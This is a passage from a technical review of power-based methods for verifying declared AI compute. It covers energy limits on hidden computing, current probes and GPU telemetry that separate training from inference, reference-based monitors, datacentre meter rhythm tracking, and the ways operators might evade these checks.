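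Re-execution also requires knowing the operator's clock speed. Otherwise, the operator could run the declared work at a different voltage, and the limit would stay near 1. The chip could attest to its own clock speed, the data centre could lock the clocks by policy, or an antenna beside the rack could pick up the clock's radio emission. Only the antenna would not rely on the operator or the chip's own security, and none of the three is ready for use.

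The largest later reduction in the limit comes from an assumption about the operator's aims. Kimpson and colleagues took one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an openly available language model, converted it to 8-bit numbers and ran it on real text. In the configuration that used less energy of the two they tested, each additional operation took 2.54 picojoules, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. If every hidden operation uses at least this much energy, the limit falls from 0.34 to 0.071.

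Ignoring hidden work that computes nothing is reasonable, but two configurations are not enough to establish the minimum energy that useful AI work needs. *Mixed-Precision Computing for Scientific Discovery* describes a shift towards number formats as small as 4 bits, which Kimpson and colleagues did not test. Such formats could let hidden work use less energy and run faster, which would raise both caps.

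The last reduction excludes idle readings taken with nothing loaded on the card, because a chip that is busy throughout the period cannot be in that state. About 70% of the remaining 0.059 comes from overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, the limit would fall to about 0.03.

The limit is also lower if we assume that the hidden work uses 16-bit numbers, as large-scale training normally does. It falls from 1.16 to 0.66 without re-execution, and from 0.34 to 0.23 with it.

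Even the lowest limit leaves room for a lot of computing at a large site. If the result for one chip scaled up in proportion, 5.9% of the capacity of 10,000 A100s would be about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, more than half the training threshold in the EU's AI Act. At a limit of 1.16, the total would be about 1.1 × 10²⁶, or 11 times the threshold. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that the result scales like this, because an operator with many chips could also choose how to divide the declared work among them.

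Other gaps in the evidence mean the real limit could be higher or lower. The measurements came from the A100's own energy counter. An external meter would also record losses in power conversion and cooling, which would widen the overhead range. The clock speed hardly varied during the tests, but an operator could vary it deliberately. On the other hand, the formula uses only total energy, and changes in power over time provide extra information. For example, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses the regular rhythm of training steps to look for training.

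### Confirming that chips are off

If the operator declares no work, h is zero and the first term of the formula disappears. The trusted declaration assumption also becomes unnecessary, since there is no declared work to confirm. Hidden computing is then at most ΔP ÷ (e_hidden × F).

An energy meter can miss hidden work on an A100 that is idle but still powered. A verifier that permits idling has to accept the highest normal idle power, which leaves the operator some energy to compute with. The overhead range of 41.2 watts would be enough to power hidden work amounting to 26% of capacity at the lowest energy per operation, or about 5% at the energy per operation of the tested AI calculation.

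Cutting the power removes this margin. An unpowered chip should draw nothing, so the verifier does not have to estimate a normal range. If the operator switches a chip back on, it must draw its baseline power before it can compute. *Energy Calculus* (2026) notes that this baseline is high even when a GPU does very little work. The lowest idle reading for the A100 was 62.9 watts. If a verifier allows 10 kilowatts for lights, cameras and other small loads in a closed hall, the operator could switch on at most about 160 A100s unnoticed, even if the chips did no computing and their servers used no power.

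The powered-off chips need their own meter. If 1,000 working A100s shared it, their overhead alone could vary by 41 kilowatts, enough to power about 650 idle A100s that were supposed to be off. Uncertainty about how much energy the declared work uses would let even more go undetected.

The meter also has to cover every source of power. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden cables and unmetered backup generators. They suggest that inspectors look for both and compare the metered power with the site's cooling equipment, electrical equipment and heat output. Scher and Thiergart would have the operator disconnect a data centre from both its main and backup supplies. The verifier could then confirm the shutdown from the power draw, together with knowledge of any on-site generators or possibly thermal images.

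Hiding power generation becomes harder as the number of chips grows. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, including the rest of their servers. Running 1,000 off the meter would therefore take about 1.3 megawatts, nearly all of which would leave the building as heat.

Cutting power to a whole site would also stop any other computing there, so Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping AI chips apart from important non-AI systems. In a mixed data centre, the operator could unplug only the AI chips, and inspectors could confirm this in person or by camera. The operator could also take the chips out of their racks and stack them on a table, where they would have no power, cooling or network connection.

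*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require operators to power off AI hardware whenever the available checks could not give enough assurance about its use. Inspectors or other approved methods would then continuously verify that it stayed off.

This check can be entirely physical. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors read the measuring devices on site under the operator's supervision, as international nuclear inspectors do, instead of receiving the readings remotely. An inspector can confirm that the chips are disconnected, check for other power supplies and write down the meter reading without a signature from any chip. Between visits, cameras or seals would have to show that nobody had reconnected the power.

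## Laboratory tests on the supply current of one GPU

An energy total does not show when the chip used the energy. An accelerator's supply current rises and falls many times a second as the chip moves between phases of its work, and in 2026 researchers began testing whether this pattern reveals that the chip is training a model. In two studies, researchers clamped a probe around the power cable of a single GPU. A third study instead used the readings that Nvidia's chips report about themselves.

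### What the probe picks up

The probe is a Rogowski coil, a loop of fine wire that closes around a cable without touching the conductor. A change in the cable's current changes the magnetic field around it, which induces a voltage in the coil, but a steady current induces none. The coil in these studies responds to variations from 34 hertz to 30 megahertz, so it records how the current fluctuates but not its average, and could not replace an energy meter.

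Training repeats three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip works back through the layers to compute the gradients. Both phases consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, which keep the arithmetic units busy. In the third phase, the weight update, the chip reads the weights and their gradients from memory, does a few simple operations on each, and writes the new weights back. Memory cannot deliver the numbers fast enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, so the supply current drops briefly. Inference has no backward pass or weight update, so it lacks this recurring dip.

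### Sorting work into three classes

*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, September 2026) is the first of the two probe studies. Gargiulo and Kulp ran 17 families of open language models, with 4 to 21 billion parameters, on one Nvidia H200, a data-centre accelerator. For each family they recorded inference and three forms of training: full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight of an existing model; LoRA; and gradient accumulation, which processes several batches before each update. Ten recordings of each combination of family and workload produced 680 traces. Another 250 came from 25 non-AI workloads, including sorting, Fourier transforms, matrix multiplication and an idle GPU. Each of the 930 traces lasted five seconds and was sampled about 10 million times per second.

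A program reduced each trace to 30 numbers that don't depend on the absolute size of the current, such as the share of the signal in each frequency band and how often the GPU went quiet. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, then classified the work as AI or not and, if it was AI, as training or not. Gargiulo and Kulp tested it on whole model families that they had kept out of its training data. It classified 97% of the traces correctly. Always guessing training, the most common class, would have been correct for 55%.

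Almost all of the signal lay below 20 kilohertz, and the phases of training differed most below 200 hertz. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to 38,000 samples per second, accuracy fell only to 94.6%. A verifier could therefore use a slower, cheaper recorder and collect much less data.

Every training recording used for the 97% result contained at least one complete weight update. For gradient accumulation, the researchers limited the number of batches per update so that a full cycle fitted into the five seconds. Large training runs have longer steps. Meta's steps for Llama 3.1 405B took 6.2 seconds, so a five-second recording would sometimes contain no update. A verifier could record for longer, but nobody has tested the detector on such runs.

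### Disguised training

Gargiulo and Kulp then acted as a dishonest operator trying to pass training off as inference. They recorded 680 more traces with four kinds of disguise: splitting the update into small pieces, slowing the training down, mixing it with inference, and mixing LoRA with inference. Every disguise slowed training. On the four models for which they report the slowdown, the GPU processed 28% to 69% fewer training tokens per second than in undisguised full fine-tuning.

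| Disguise | Training speed lost | Caught by a detector that had seen only honest work | Caught by a detector that had also seen the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split update | 28–56% | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed training | 39–42% | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixed with inference | 48–56% | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 34–69% | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an extra rule | 34–69% | 90–100% | 98–100% |

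The detection ranges are 95% intervals across the 17 model families.

LoRA changes few values, so its update is short. It filled only about 1% of the recording when surrounded by inference. The forest's 30 numbers describe the five seconds as a whole, so such a brief event has little effect on them. The extra rule instead searches for a short, deep dip in the signal with most of its strength at low frequencies, and relabels the recording as training if it finds one.

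This added 2.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate of the detector in the last column, measured on honest recordings that had played no part in setting the rule. A GPU that serves users all day produces 17,280 five-second windows, so the increase means about 430 extra false flags a day. A verifier would have to require several suspicious windows before investigating, and Gargiulo and Kulp did not test how that would affect detection.

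The loss of speed is itself a deterrent, because the operator would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time to process the same number of training tokens. The burden would be smaller for an operator with real customers, since some of the inference that hides the training could be work it had to do anyway.

### The chip's own counters

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) had already shown that much less frequent readings can identify training. Nvidia GPUs report measurements such as power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds through standard software. Rahman and Tajdari collected nine of these measurements once a second, without slowing the chip or adding equipment. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200. Their detector, also a random forest, distinguished training from other work with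 98.2% accuracy and a false-alarm rate of 3.1%.

They covered far more hardware than the probe studies. Whenever they left one GPU model out of the detector's training data and tested on it, accuracy was at least 99.4%. They also spread disguised training over up to eight GPUs in one server, and the detector caught at least 99.6% of it. Gargiulo and Kulp see these results as a reason to expect the electrical fingerprint to carry over between devices too, although they tested only one.

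Rahman and Tajdari developed 20 families of disguise over five rounds, retraining the detector after each. The detector averaged 92.2% against disguises it had not been trained on. In the last round, the simulated operator could inspect the previous detector and design disguises around its weaknesses, and some of these evaded it up to 94% of the time. After retraining on the remaining disguises, the detector caught 87% of one such family and 43% of the other, which again mixed LoRA with inference.

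No probe study has given the operator this advantage, so the rates in the table above are probably too favourable to the verifier. On its own, the forest that used probe data did only somewhat better against mixed LoRA than the one that used the counters. The probe's main technical advantage is speed, because an update that fills 1% of a five-second recording lasts about 50 milliseconds, and readings taken once a second would mostly blur or miss it.

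A more important difference is who controls the measurement. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the operator cannot alter the counters or substitute false readings, but current chips do not justify that assumption. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) report in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that software with high-level access to the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that Nvidia's H100 has no sealed log. An operator could therefore replay old inference readings while training a model. To prevent this, Rahman and Tajdari's method would need a protected way to read the counters, readings signed with a key built into the hardware, and secure boot for the monitoring software, so it would again depend on signatures that a quantum computer could forge.

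Rahman has since proposed a rig with external sensors, including a Rogowski coil, microphones and a thermal camera. The project page on Manifund, a funding site, cites the risk of forged readings as the reason. In one of the original tests, on a desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's reported power with readings from a smart plug at the wall. During honest work the two agreed well, with the plug recording 0.97 watts for each extra watt that the GPU reported. In some disguised runs, though, the rest of the computer drew 180 to 230 watts, against 68 to 80 watts in honest AI and scientific work. The plug measured this extra power, but the GPU's counters missed it completely.

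### Comparing the current with the declared work

A classifier has to learn from examples of training, including the disguises that the verifier expects. Scher and Thiergart suggested an alternative that needs no such examples, in which a verifier records the operator's chips while they do permitted work and later flags anything that looks different. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) reports what appears to be the first test of this idea with an external sensor.

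He used the same type of coil on an H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 samples per second. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, writing replies and idling. The check has four steps.

1. A program cuts the recordings of declared work into five-second windows and reduces each to 25 numbers, much like those that Gargiulo and Kulp used.
2. An isolation forest learns from these windows. It builds 500 trees that split the data at random, and a window that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual and gets a high score. Kimpson calls the recordings used here the fit.
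3. A second set of recordings of declared work fixes the threshold, at the score that only 5% of its windows exceed.
4. The monitor scores a new window every second and raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

The reference consists of the fit and the threshold recordings. With a complete reference, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows in each of five groups of disguised training, although it had not learned from any of them. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the windows in which the GPU was generating replies and 0.1% of idle windows.

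Kimpson then ran it as a continuous monitor over a day of recordings that contained 188 usable episodes of training hidden among declared inference. The shortest lasted 5.1 seconds and the longest four minutes. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds. (In 47 cases an alarm was already on when the episode began. Kimpson counted these as detected because the monitor rarely flagged the gaps between episodes.)

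The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the GPU was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time. The detector raised no false alarms during those 28 minutes of inference, but that is statistically compatible with a rate as high as six an hour. Honest and dishonest work also had similar scores, with declared windows between 0.39 and 0.68 and training between 0.66 and 0.71. The lowest score in the hidden run that was hardest to separate was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629.

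An alarm means that the GPU did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI work. It also flagged a run that performed all the steps of training and then discarded the updates. Kimpson therefore treats an alarm as grounds for an inquiry. The absence of an alarm does not establish which model ran. Every AI workload in the study used one small model design with 168 million parameters, so it is unknown whether the monitor would notice a different model doing the declared kind of work.

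Kimpson also rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested them on his own. The version trained only on undisguised workloads missed the hardest hidden run. The version also trained on disguised ones caught it, but labelled every window of prompt reading as training. The comparison is rough, because his rebuilt classifier performed somewhat worse than the original on the original data. The confusion is still plausible, because reading a prompt is a forward pass over a lot of text at once, which is limited by arithmetic much as training is. Rahman and Tajdari found that 35% of 286 non-training configurations had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

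Both methods fail on honest work that is missing from their data. A classifier may label it as training, while the reference check flags it as undeclared. The operator can fix the second problem by declaring the work and letting the verifier record it, but the check then depends entirely on the quality of the reference.

### When the reference is wrong

Kimpson deliberately damaged the reference in several ways, and some of the resulting failures were obvious. When he left idling and prompt reading out of both sets of recordings, the monitor's alarm was on for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. A verifier would notice this at once and make the missing recordings.

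Other failures gave no sign, and one of them can happen without anyone cheating. When the monitor was fitted only on reply writing but the threshold recordings also included idling, the idle windows scored high and raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above the scores of the hidden training. The monitor missed all 188 episodes of hidden training but, like a working monitor, raised no alarm on declared work.

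An operator can cheat by training while the verifier records the reference. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows used to set the threshold cut the detection rate for the hardest hidden run from 100% to zero. Contaminating the data used to fit the monitor took a slightly larger share of training. At 7%, the monitor no longer flagged a full fine-tuning run, though it still flagged LoRA.

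The verifier can test for such failures by running some training itself and checking that the alarm goes off. This test would have exposed the raised threshold, because that monitor flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training windows. It would have missed the 90 seconds of contamination, because the monitor still flagged over 99% of ordinary training afterward. To catch the second kind of failure, the test cases have to resemble the disguised training that the verifier is worried about, which brings back some of the guesswork that the reference check was supposed to remove.

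Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the reference recordings and spread them over several days. In a small side test, a reference from a few minutes of one recording flagged 29% of honest reply writing from other days. Witnessing is the harder requirement because the verifier has to know that the chip ran only the declared work during the recording. The supply current cannot establish this, since the recording is meant to calibrate it, so the verifier needs another source of assurance, such as inspectors who load the software themselves. Kimpson compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the difficulty is proving that the template is genuine.

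### From one GPU to a data centre

Both probe studies used a single H200 hosted by the same firm, Amodo Design, so they provide no direct evidence on how much the signal varies between cards, chip models, cooling systems or power supplies. The models they ran also fit on one GPU. In a large training run, chips wait for one another and exchange gradients, which should change the pattern of current draw. Rahman and Tajdari's results on eight-GPU servers suggest that the extra traffic makes training easier to recognise, but their evidence comes from counters that include data transfer, which a current probe does not measure directly.

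The declared work was also simpler than a commercial service's. Gargiulo and Kulp ran one task in a loop throughout each trace, and Kimpson recorded prompt reading and reply writing separately. A busy service may run several models and mix prompt reading with reply writing. Under the reference check, the verifier would have to record each kind of work, and Kimpson did not test how the reference's size grows as the operator declares more kinds.

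If Kimpson's rate of one false alarm in 8.8 hours held for every chip, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. This estimate rests on a single alarm and could be far off, but a verifier still could not investigate each chip separately. It would need to look for many chips raising alarms together, which a large training run should cause. The laboratory tests contain no data on how often honest work would also cause this.

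Baker and colleagues expect that checking claims with small error margins may take one sensor per accelerator, which would mean making and installing millions of them. They cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack would be far cheaper, but several chips would then share one signal, and neither laboratory study tried to separate the signals of individual chips.

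The sensors are cheap. Rahman's budget on Manifund lists a Rogowski coil at $150, so two million would cost $300 million. That is about 0.5% of the price of two million accelerators, which Baker and colleagues assume cost $30,000 each. The $300 million leaves out recorders, protective enclosures, analysis equipment and labour. Access to the wiring may be a bigger obstacle than price. The H200 in the experiments draws most of its power through a cable that a coil can fit around, but Kimpson's probe missed the power drawn through the card's slot. According to Baker and colleagues, measuring individual chips precisely may require redesigned servers with a measuring component between each chip and its power supply.

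Putting probes on only some of the chips would save money, but an operator that could see the probes would train on the other chips. The verifier would have to move the probes without warning or keep people away from the hardware.

Operators also have reason to object to the probes, since a probe that can expose hidden training might also leak trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that used physical signals from GPUs to recover the design and weights of neural networks, and others that reconstructed users' text. Sampling more slowly would reduce the risk, as would analysing the signal on site and releasing only the result. Local analysis would also avoid sending out the raw data, which would amount to about 40 gigabytes per second for 100,000 GPUs at Kimpson's sampling rate and two bytes per sample. But the verifier would then depend on the device that does the analysis, and on a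 way to get its result out of the building unaltered.

Baker and colleagues regard power-based classification as a supplement to other checks, because telling training from inference is not enough to enforce rules on particular kinds of training or use. It fits the narrower goal of detecting undeclared training. A verifier with that goal may not need a probe on every chip, since the chips in a large run are synchronized and the changes in their combined power draw could be detectable at the site's electricity meter. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* simulates this approach.

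## Simulated power metering of a whole data centre

A meter on a data centre's main supply reads the combined draw of every chip behind it, so nobody would need access to the chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated such a meter in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026). Total energy sets only a loose limit on hidden computing, so they looked for a regular rhythm in the power draw.

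### The pulse of a large training run

In a large training run, the chips compute at nearly full power, then exchange gradients while most of their arithmetic circuits are idle. Every chip must wait for the slowest one before starting the next step, so they all change phase together. *EasyRider* (2026), a design for rack power supplies, gives the example of a job on 50,000 GPUs that might draw 35 megawatts (MW) while computing and 7 MW while communicating.

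Copies of a model that serve users are not synchronised, so the fluctuations in their power draw partly cancel. If the power draw of 10,000 chips varies independently by about 1 watt each, the total varies by about 100 watts, because the variation in the total grows with the square root of the number of chips. If the chips vary in step, the total varies by about 10,000 watts.

A power spectrum shows how much of a signal's variation happens at each frequency. If every training step took exactly one second, the variation would be concentrated at 1 hertz (Hz, cycles per second) and appear as a narrow peak, called a line. Inference spreads its variation over a wide range of frequencies and produces no line.

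Real steps vary in length. Random step-to-step differences widen the spectral line, and slower changes move it. Because each step waits for the slowest chip, one overheating GPU or congested network link slows the whole run. Production clusters have lost tens of percent of their speed this way, for tens of seconds to hours. A slowdown of that size would move a line at 1 Hz by a few tenths of a hertz. Over a long recording, the line spreads across many frequencies, and a test for a sharp peak at one frequency no longer detects it.

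### Following a moving line

Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method called Viterbi tracking from sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers, who also search for faint tones that change pitch.

1. The program cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and computes a spectrum for each. Together these form a spectrogram, a grid of 36 frames by 23 narrow frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz.
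2. In each frame, it takes the logarithm of the power in every bin and subtracts the logarithm of the median bin. The resulting contrast map shows how far each bin stands out from the others at that moment. A general rise in the site's power cancels out.
3. It searches for the best path through the map, with one bin per frame. A path's score is the sum of its contrasts minus 1 for every bin it moves between frames.
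4. It divides the score by the number of frames and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold.

In an invented example, a line has a contrast of 3 in the same bin for two frames. In the third frame it moves up by one bin, and the contrast in the old bin falls to 0.5. A path that follows the line scores 3 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 8, where the 1 is a penalty for moving, while a path that stays put scores 6.5, so the tracker follows the line. If the line had jumped four bins, following it would have scored only 5, and the tracker would have stayed put. The penalty helps separate training from noise because noise peaks jump around at random, so a path that chases them loses most of what it gains.

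There are 23³⁶ possible paths, but the program does not have to try them all. As it moves from frame to frame, it keeps only the best path to each bin.

### Results without concealment

In the simulated data centre, one large training run accounts for 90% of the computing equipment's peak power, and four small training runs and four fine-tuning runs account for the rest. The honest version replaces the large run with inference and keeps the small jobs, so the detector must distinguish one strong line from several weak ones. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold so that 1% of recordings from the honest version exceeded it.

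The tracker detected every training run when the line drifted by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at 1.5 Hz, the largest drift tested. A test that looks for a peak at a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the line was steady, but only 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with 0.4 Hz. The reported slowdowns would cause drift in about this range. An idealised test given the exact statistical properties of both kinds of recording detected every run, so the tracker did almost as well.

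These results require a meter that takes at least two readings per second and averages each over no more than half a second. At one reading per second, detection dropped to 33%, because recording a cycle takes at least two readings. Averaging each reading over a full second cut detection to 32%, even at 20 readings per second, because the average covers both the high and low phases of a one-second step, which cancel out.

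The tracker needs at least two readings per second. At that rate, steps shorter than a second show up as a false, slower rhythm, which the tracker can still find. A meter that filters out fast changes before sampling would remove this rhythm, so it would need about 3.4 readings per second to cover the whole frequency band.

The five- to fifteen-minute intervals that utilities use for scheduling are therefore useless for this purpose, but suitable instruments already exist. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) notes that the phasor measurement units on power grids report 30 or 60 times per second. A meter taking 20 two-byte readings per second would record only about 3.5 megabytes a day, so an inspector could collect months of readings in person.

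### The cost of hiding

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to classify a state's computing by its power draw if the state was trying to hide it. Kimpson and colleagues gave their simulated operator full knowledge of the detector, its threshold and the meter. They tested eight kinds of concealment at 46 settings in total, and at 43 of those settings the tracker still caught at least 95% of five-minute windows.

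The table shows the three kinds that hid anything from the tracker, with a later variant of one of them.

| What the operator changes | Most windows hidden from fixed-frequency tests | Most windows hidden from the tracker | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pauses between steps | 88% | 24% | 159% more time |
| A wandering pace | 71% | 3% | 356% more time |
| Uneven steps, larger on average | 88% | 55% | 267% more computing |
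| Uneven steps, same average size | Not reported | 73% | 93% more computing |

Pauses waste chip time. Varying the amount of work in each step keeps the chips busy, but the model learns less from the same data. The usual approximation for the progress made in one step is

B ÷ (B + N)

where B is the amount of data in the step and N is the noise scale, which measures how much gradients differ between samples of the data. Kimpson and colleagues measured a noise scale of about 14 units in their training runs, where an honest step used 8 units. An honest step therefore makes 8 ÷ 22 = 0.36 of the largest possible progress. A step with eight times the data makes 64 ÷ 78 = 0.82, only 2.3 times as much.

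To measure directly how much extra data the uneven schedules needed to reach the same prediction error, the researchers trained a language model with 30 million parameters on one A100. The schedule with larger steps needed 267% more data, whereas the formula had predicted 163%. The other schedule needed 93% more, which fell to 81% after they tuned its training settings.

Nobody has measured these costs on a large model. They could be lower, because the formula predicts that large steps are less wasteful when the noise scale is bigger. For the schedule with larger steps, the predicted cost falls from 184% at a noise scale of 8 units to 53% at 128. An operator who values secrecy over money might accept either cost.

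The simulation is also weaker evidence than it seems that a run cannot be hidden among other work. When Kimpson and colleagues reduced the large run's share of the power to as little as 20%, the tracker still flagged every window. However, they gave the freed share to small training and fine-tuning jobs, which produce lines of their own. In a separate test, different detectors also caught a run every time when it made up half the load alongside unrelated work. Neither test covers a modest training run inside a very large inference site.

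### Watching for a whole day

Training runs last for weeks, so an operator has to avoid detection in thousands of five-minute windows. But with 288 windows a day and a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest site would trigger about three alarms daily.

Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the windows into a running total that starts at 1. For each window, the program finds p, the share of 5,000 simulated honest windows that scored at least as high, and multiplies the total by 1 ÷ (2√p). A window in the top 1% multiplies it by at least 5, and a typical honest window by about 0.7. The program raises an alarm when the total passes 1,000. If every window in a run outscored all 5,000 honest ones, each would multiply the total by 35, and the alarm would go off after ten minutes.

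If the windows are independent of one another, an honest site has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering this alarm, however long the verifier watches. The simulation produced three false alarms in 2,000 honest days, which is consistent with that limit. At a real site, false alarms might cluster, for example because the same background job runs for weeks, and the guarantee would then fail.

| Time observed | Uneven steps, larger on average: runs caught | Uneven steps, same average size: runs caught |
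|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 68% | 44% |
| 6 hours | 100% | 75% |
| 24 hours | 100% | 87% |

Watching for longer would barely help with the remaining 13%, because in almost all of those runs the total did not tend to grow.

The 87% detection rate is an average over 200 runs whose step lengths Kimpson and colleagues chose at random. Concealment worked best in a middle range that covers about 40% of those lengths. If all the escapes came from that range, an operator able to choose its step length would escape detection over the day about a third of the time. Adding up the evidence from all possible paths, instead of using only the best one, could prevent some of these escapes. It raised detection of the hardest windows from 28% to 36%.

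### Regular loads that are not training

The tracker detects a regular schedule, whatever computing produces it. Kimpson and colleagues tested five loads that involve no training, including a non-AI calculation with a training-like cycle and inference requests that arrive at regular intervals. Three detectors that combine several features of the power trace each flagged at least 97% of the recordings of each load. The test's design partly explains this result, because some of the loads were made by slightly altering the simulated training signal. Still, no detector can distinguish two loads that produce the same power trace.

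A compliant site could produce such a rhythm if its servers only read prompts or work through a large batch of evaluations, since they may then repeat the same cycle for hours. The hardware can also produce one, as the A100's power controller did between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever the chip's load varied. This should matter less at a large site because the controllers on different chips are not synchronised.

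Gravitational-wave observatories list the frequencies at which their own equipment produces noise and ignore signals that match. A verifier could do the same for each data centre, but an operator who knew the list could hide training by making its power draw fluctuate at a listed frequency. As with Kimpson's single-GPU monitor, an alarm is therefore only grounds for an inquiry.

The method also does not measure the size of a run. If an agreement allows fine-tuning or small training runs, their lines will appear too, and the verifier would need other evidence to tell whether a line comes from a permitted job.

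### Comparison with measured power

All of this evidence comes from simulated power traces. Ko and Zhu (2025) built the training model to study power grid stability in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*. They took its values from published reports: a rhythm near 1 Hz, computing phases that fill 55–80% of each step, and a 30% drop in power during synchronisation. Measurements from the newest data centres were not public.

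The best published check is *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), which contains production data from Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia. The data confirm the basic pattern at full scale, with power swings large enough to show across the whole data centre and on the grid. Power during communication can fall close to idle, a much deeper drop than 30%, which would make the line easier to detect.

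The timing fits less well. The tracker searches for steps lasting between 0.6 and 3.3 seconds, but Choukse and colleagues report power cycles from around a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. Meta's steps for Llama 3.1 405B lasted 6.2 seconds (0.16 Hz), which is outside the search band. Kimpson and colleagues argue that an operator who lengthened its steps to escape the band would lose learning efficiency, but Meta's steps were long enough to fall outside it even though Meta wasn't trying to avoid detection.

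The verifier could search lower frequencies by using longer frames. The current 16-second frame holds 16 one-second steps, and a frame would have to last about 100 seconds to hold 16 steps of 6.2 seconds each. That is practical for a run lasting months, but nobody has tested it. If power changes abruptly within each cycle, the spectrum also contains weaker lines at multiples of the cycle's frequency, and some of those would fall inside the band already searched.

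At least one long record comes from the grid side, a year of measurements by the Virginia utility Dominion. According to Cheerla's review, which had not been peer reviewed, it contained a data-centre load cycling at about 0.40 Hz, which engineers at first mistook for a stability problem. The record shows that a regular computing rhythm can pass through a building's electrical equipment and reach an outside meter, but not that the rhythm came from training. 0.40 Hz is also within the range of the A100's controller line.

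The inference model has weaker support. Kimpson and colleagues wrote it from descriptions of how serving software schedules requests and did not check it against measured power. They deliberately made inference noisy, which should make training harder to detect. But if real inference is more regular than their model, the true false-alarm rate could be well above 1%.

Suitable data exist on a small scale. For *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) measured the power use of Nvidia H100s ten times per second during training, fine-tuning and inference, and published the results. Their largest training jobs used 64 GPUs. Large cloud companies rarely disclose their loads, so they estimated the power of a whole facility with a model.

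### Training without a common rhythm

The tracker looks for chips that work in step. In asynchronous training, groups of chips update the model without waiting for one another, so their power swings no longer line up. Choukse and colleagues note that this avoids the power problem but can make models less accurate and training less reliable. Kimpson and colleagues did not include asynchronous training in their main tests. In a side test on a loosely timed run, their three detectors flagged 47%, 59% and 100% of the recordings.

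Training methods that get around bandwidth limits can also exploit this weakness. An operator that trains across slow links lets each pod work alone for many steps, so the pods do not need to stay synchronised. If 10,000 GPUs worked in 78 independent pods of 128, the square-root rule implies that their combined power swing would be about nine times smaller than that of a synchronised run. A verifier should therefore not treat a bandwidth limit and a power meter as independent checks.

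### Energy storage and smoothing

A battery or a bank of capacitors between the chips and the meter could hide the rhythm completely without slowing training. It would supply extra power while the chips compute and recharge while they communicate, so the meter would record a steady load. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate this.

The store would not need to hold much energy. If the 50,000-GPU job that swings between 35 and 7 MW runs in one-second steps and spends 70% of each step computing, its average draw is 26.6 MW. During the computing phase, the store has to supply the 8.4 MW above that average for 0.7 seconds, which comes to about 1.6 kilowatt-hours. The expense comes from the power electronics, which must handle nearly 20 MW while recharging the store, and from the wear of 86,400 cycles a day.

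Honest operators have good reason to install such equipment, because large power swings can damage generators and destabilise the grid. According to Cheerla, the US utility Southern Company limits a facility's oscillations between 0.1 and 5 Hz to 10 MW. That limit would still allow a swing of very roughly 30% for the 35 MW job, about the depth in Ko and Zhu's model, but only about 3% for a job ten times the size.

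Smoothing is also becoming a standard feature. Nvidia's GB200 hardware has built-in minimum power levels and limits on how fast power can change. *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters* (BrijeshW, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, recommends energy storage for all steady fluctuations and smoothing by the GPUs for the start and end of jobs. A verifier could not treat a flat load as suspicious if every well-run site had one.

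In reply, Kimpson and colleagues propose moving the meter, or adding another, between the energy store and the chips, where the load still pulses. A meter on the store would also work, because the store has to charge and discharge in time with the training steps. Either option is simple if one large store serves the whole building.

Metering is harder if the energy store sits inside each rack, as in the designs from Microsoft and *EasyRider*, because the meters then have to go into the racks too. A site with 100,000 GPUs in racks of 72 would have about 1,400 racks to meter, far fewer than 100,000 probes. But inspectors would need access to the racks, so the verifier would lose the main advantage of a meter at the building's edge.

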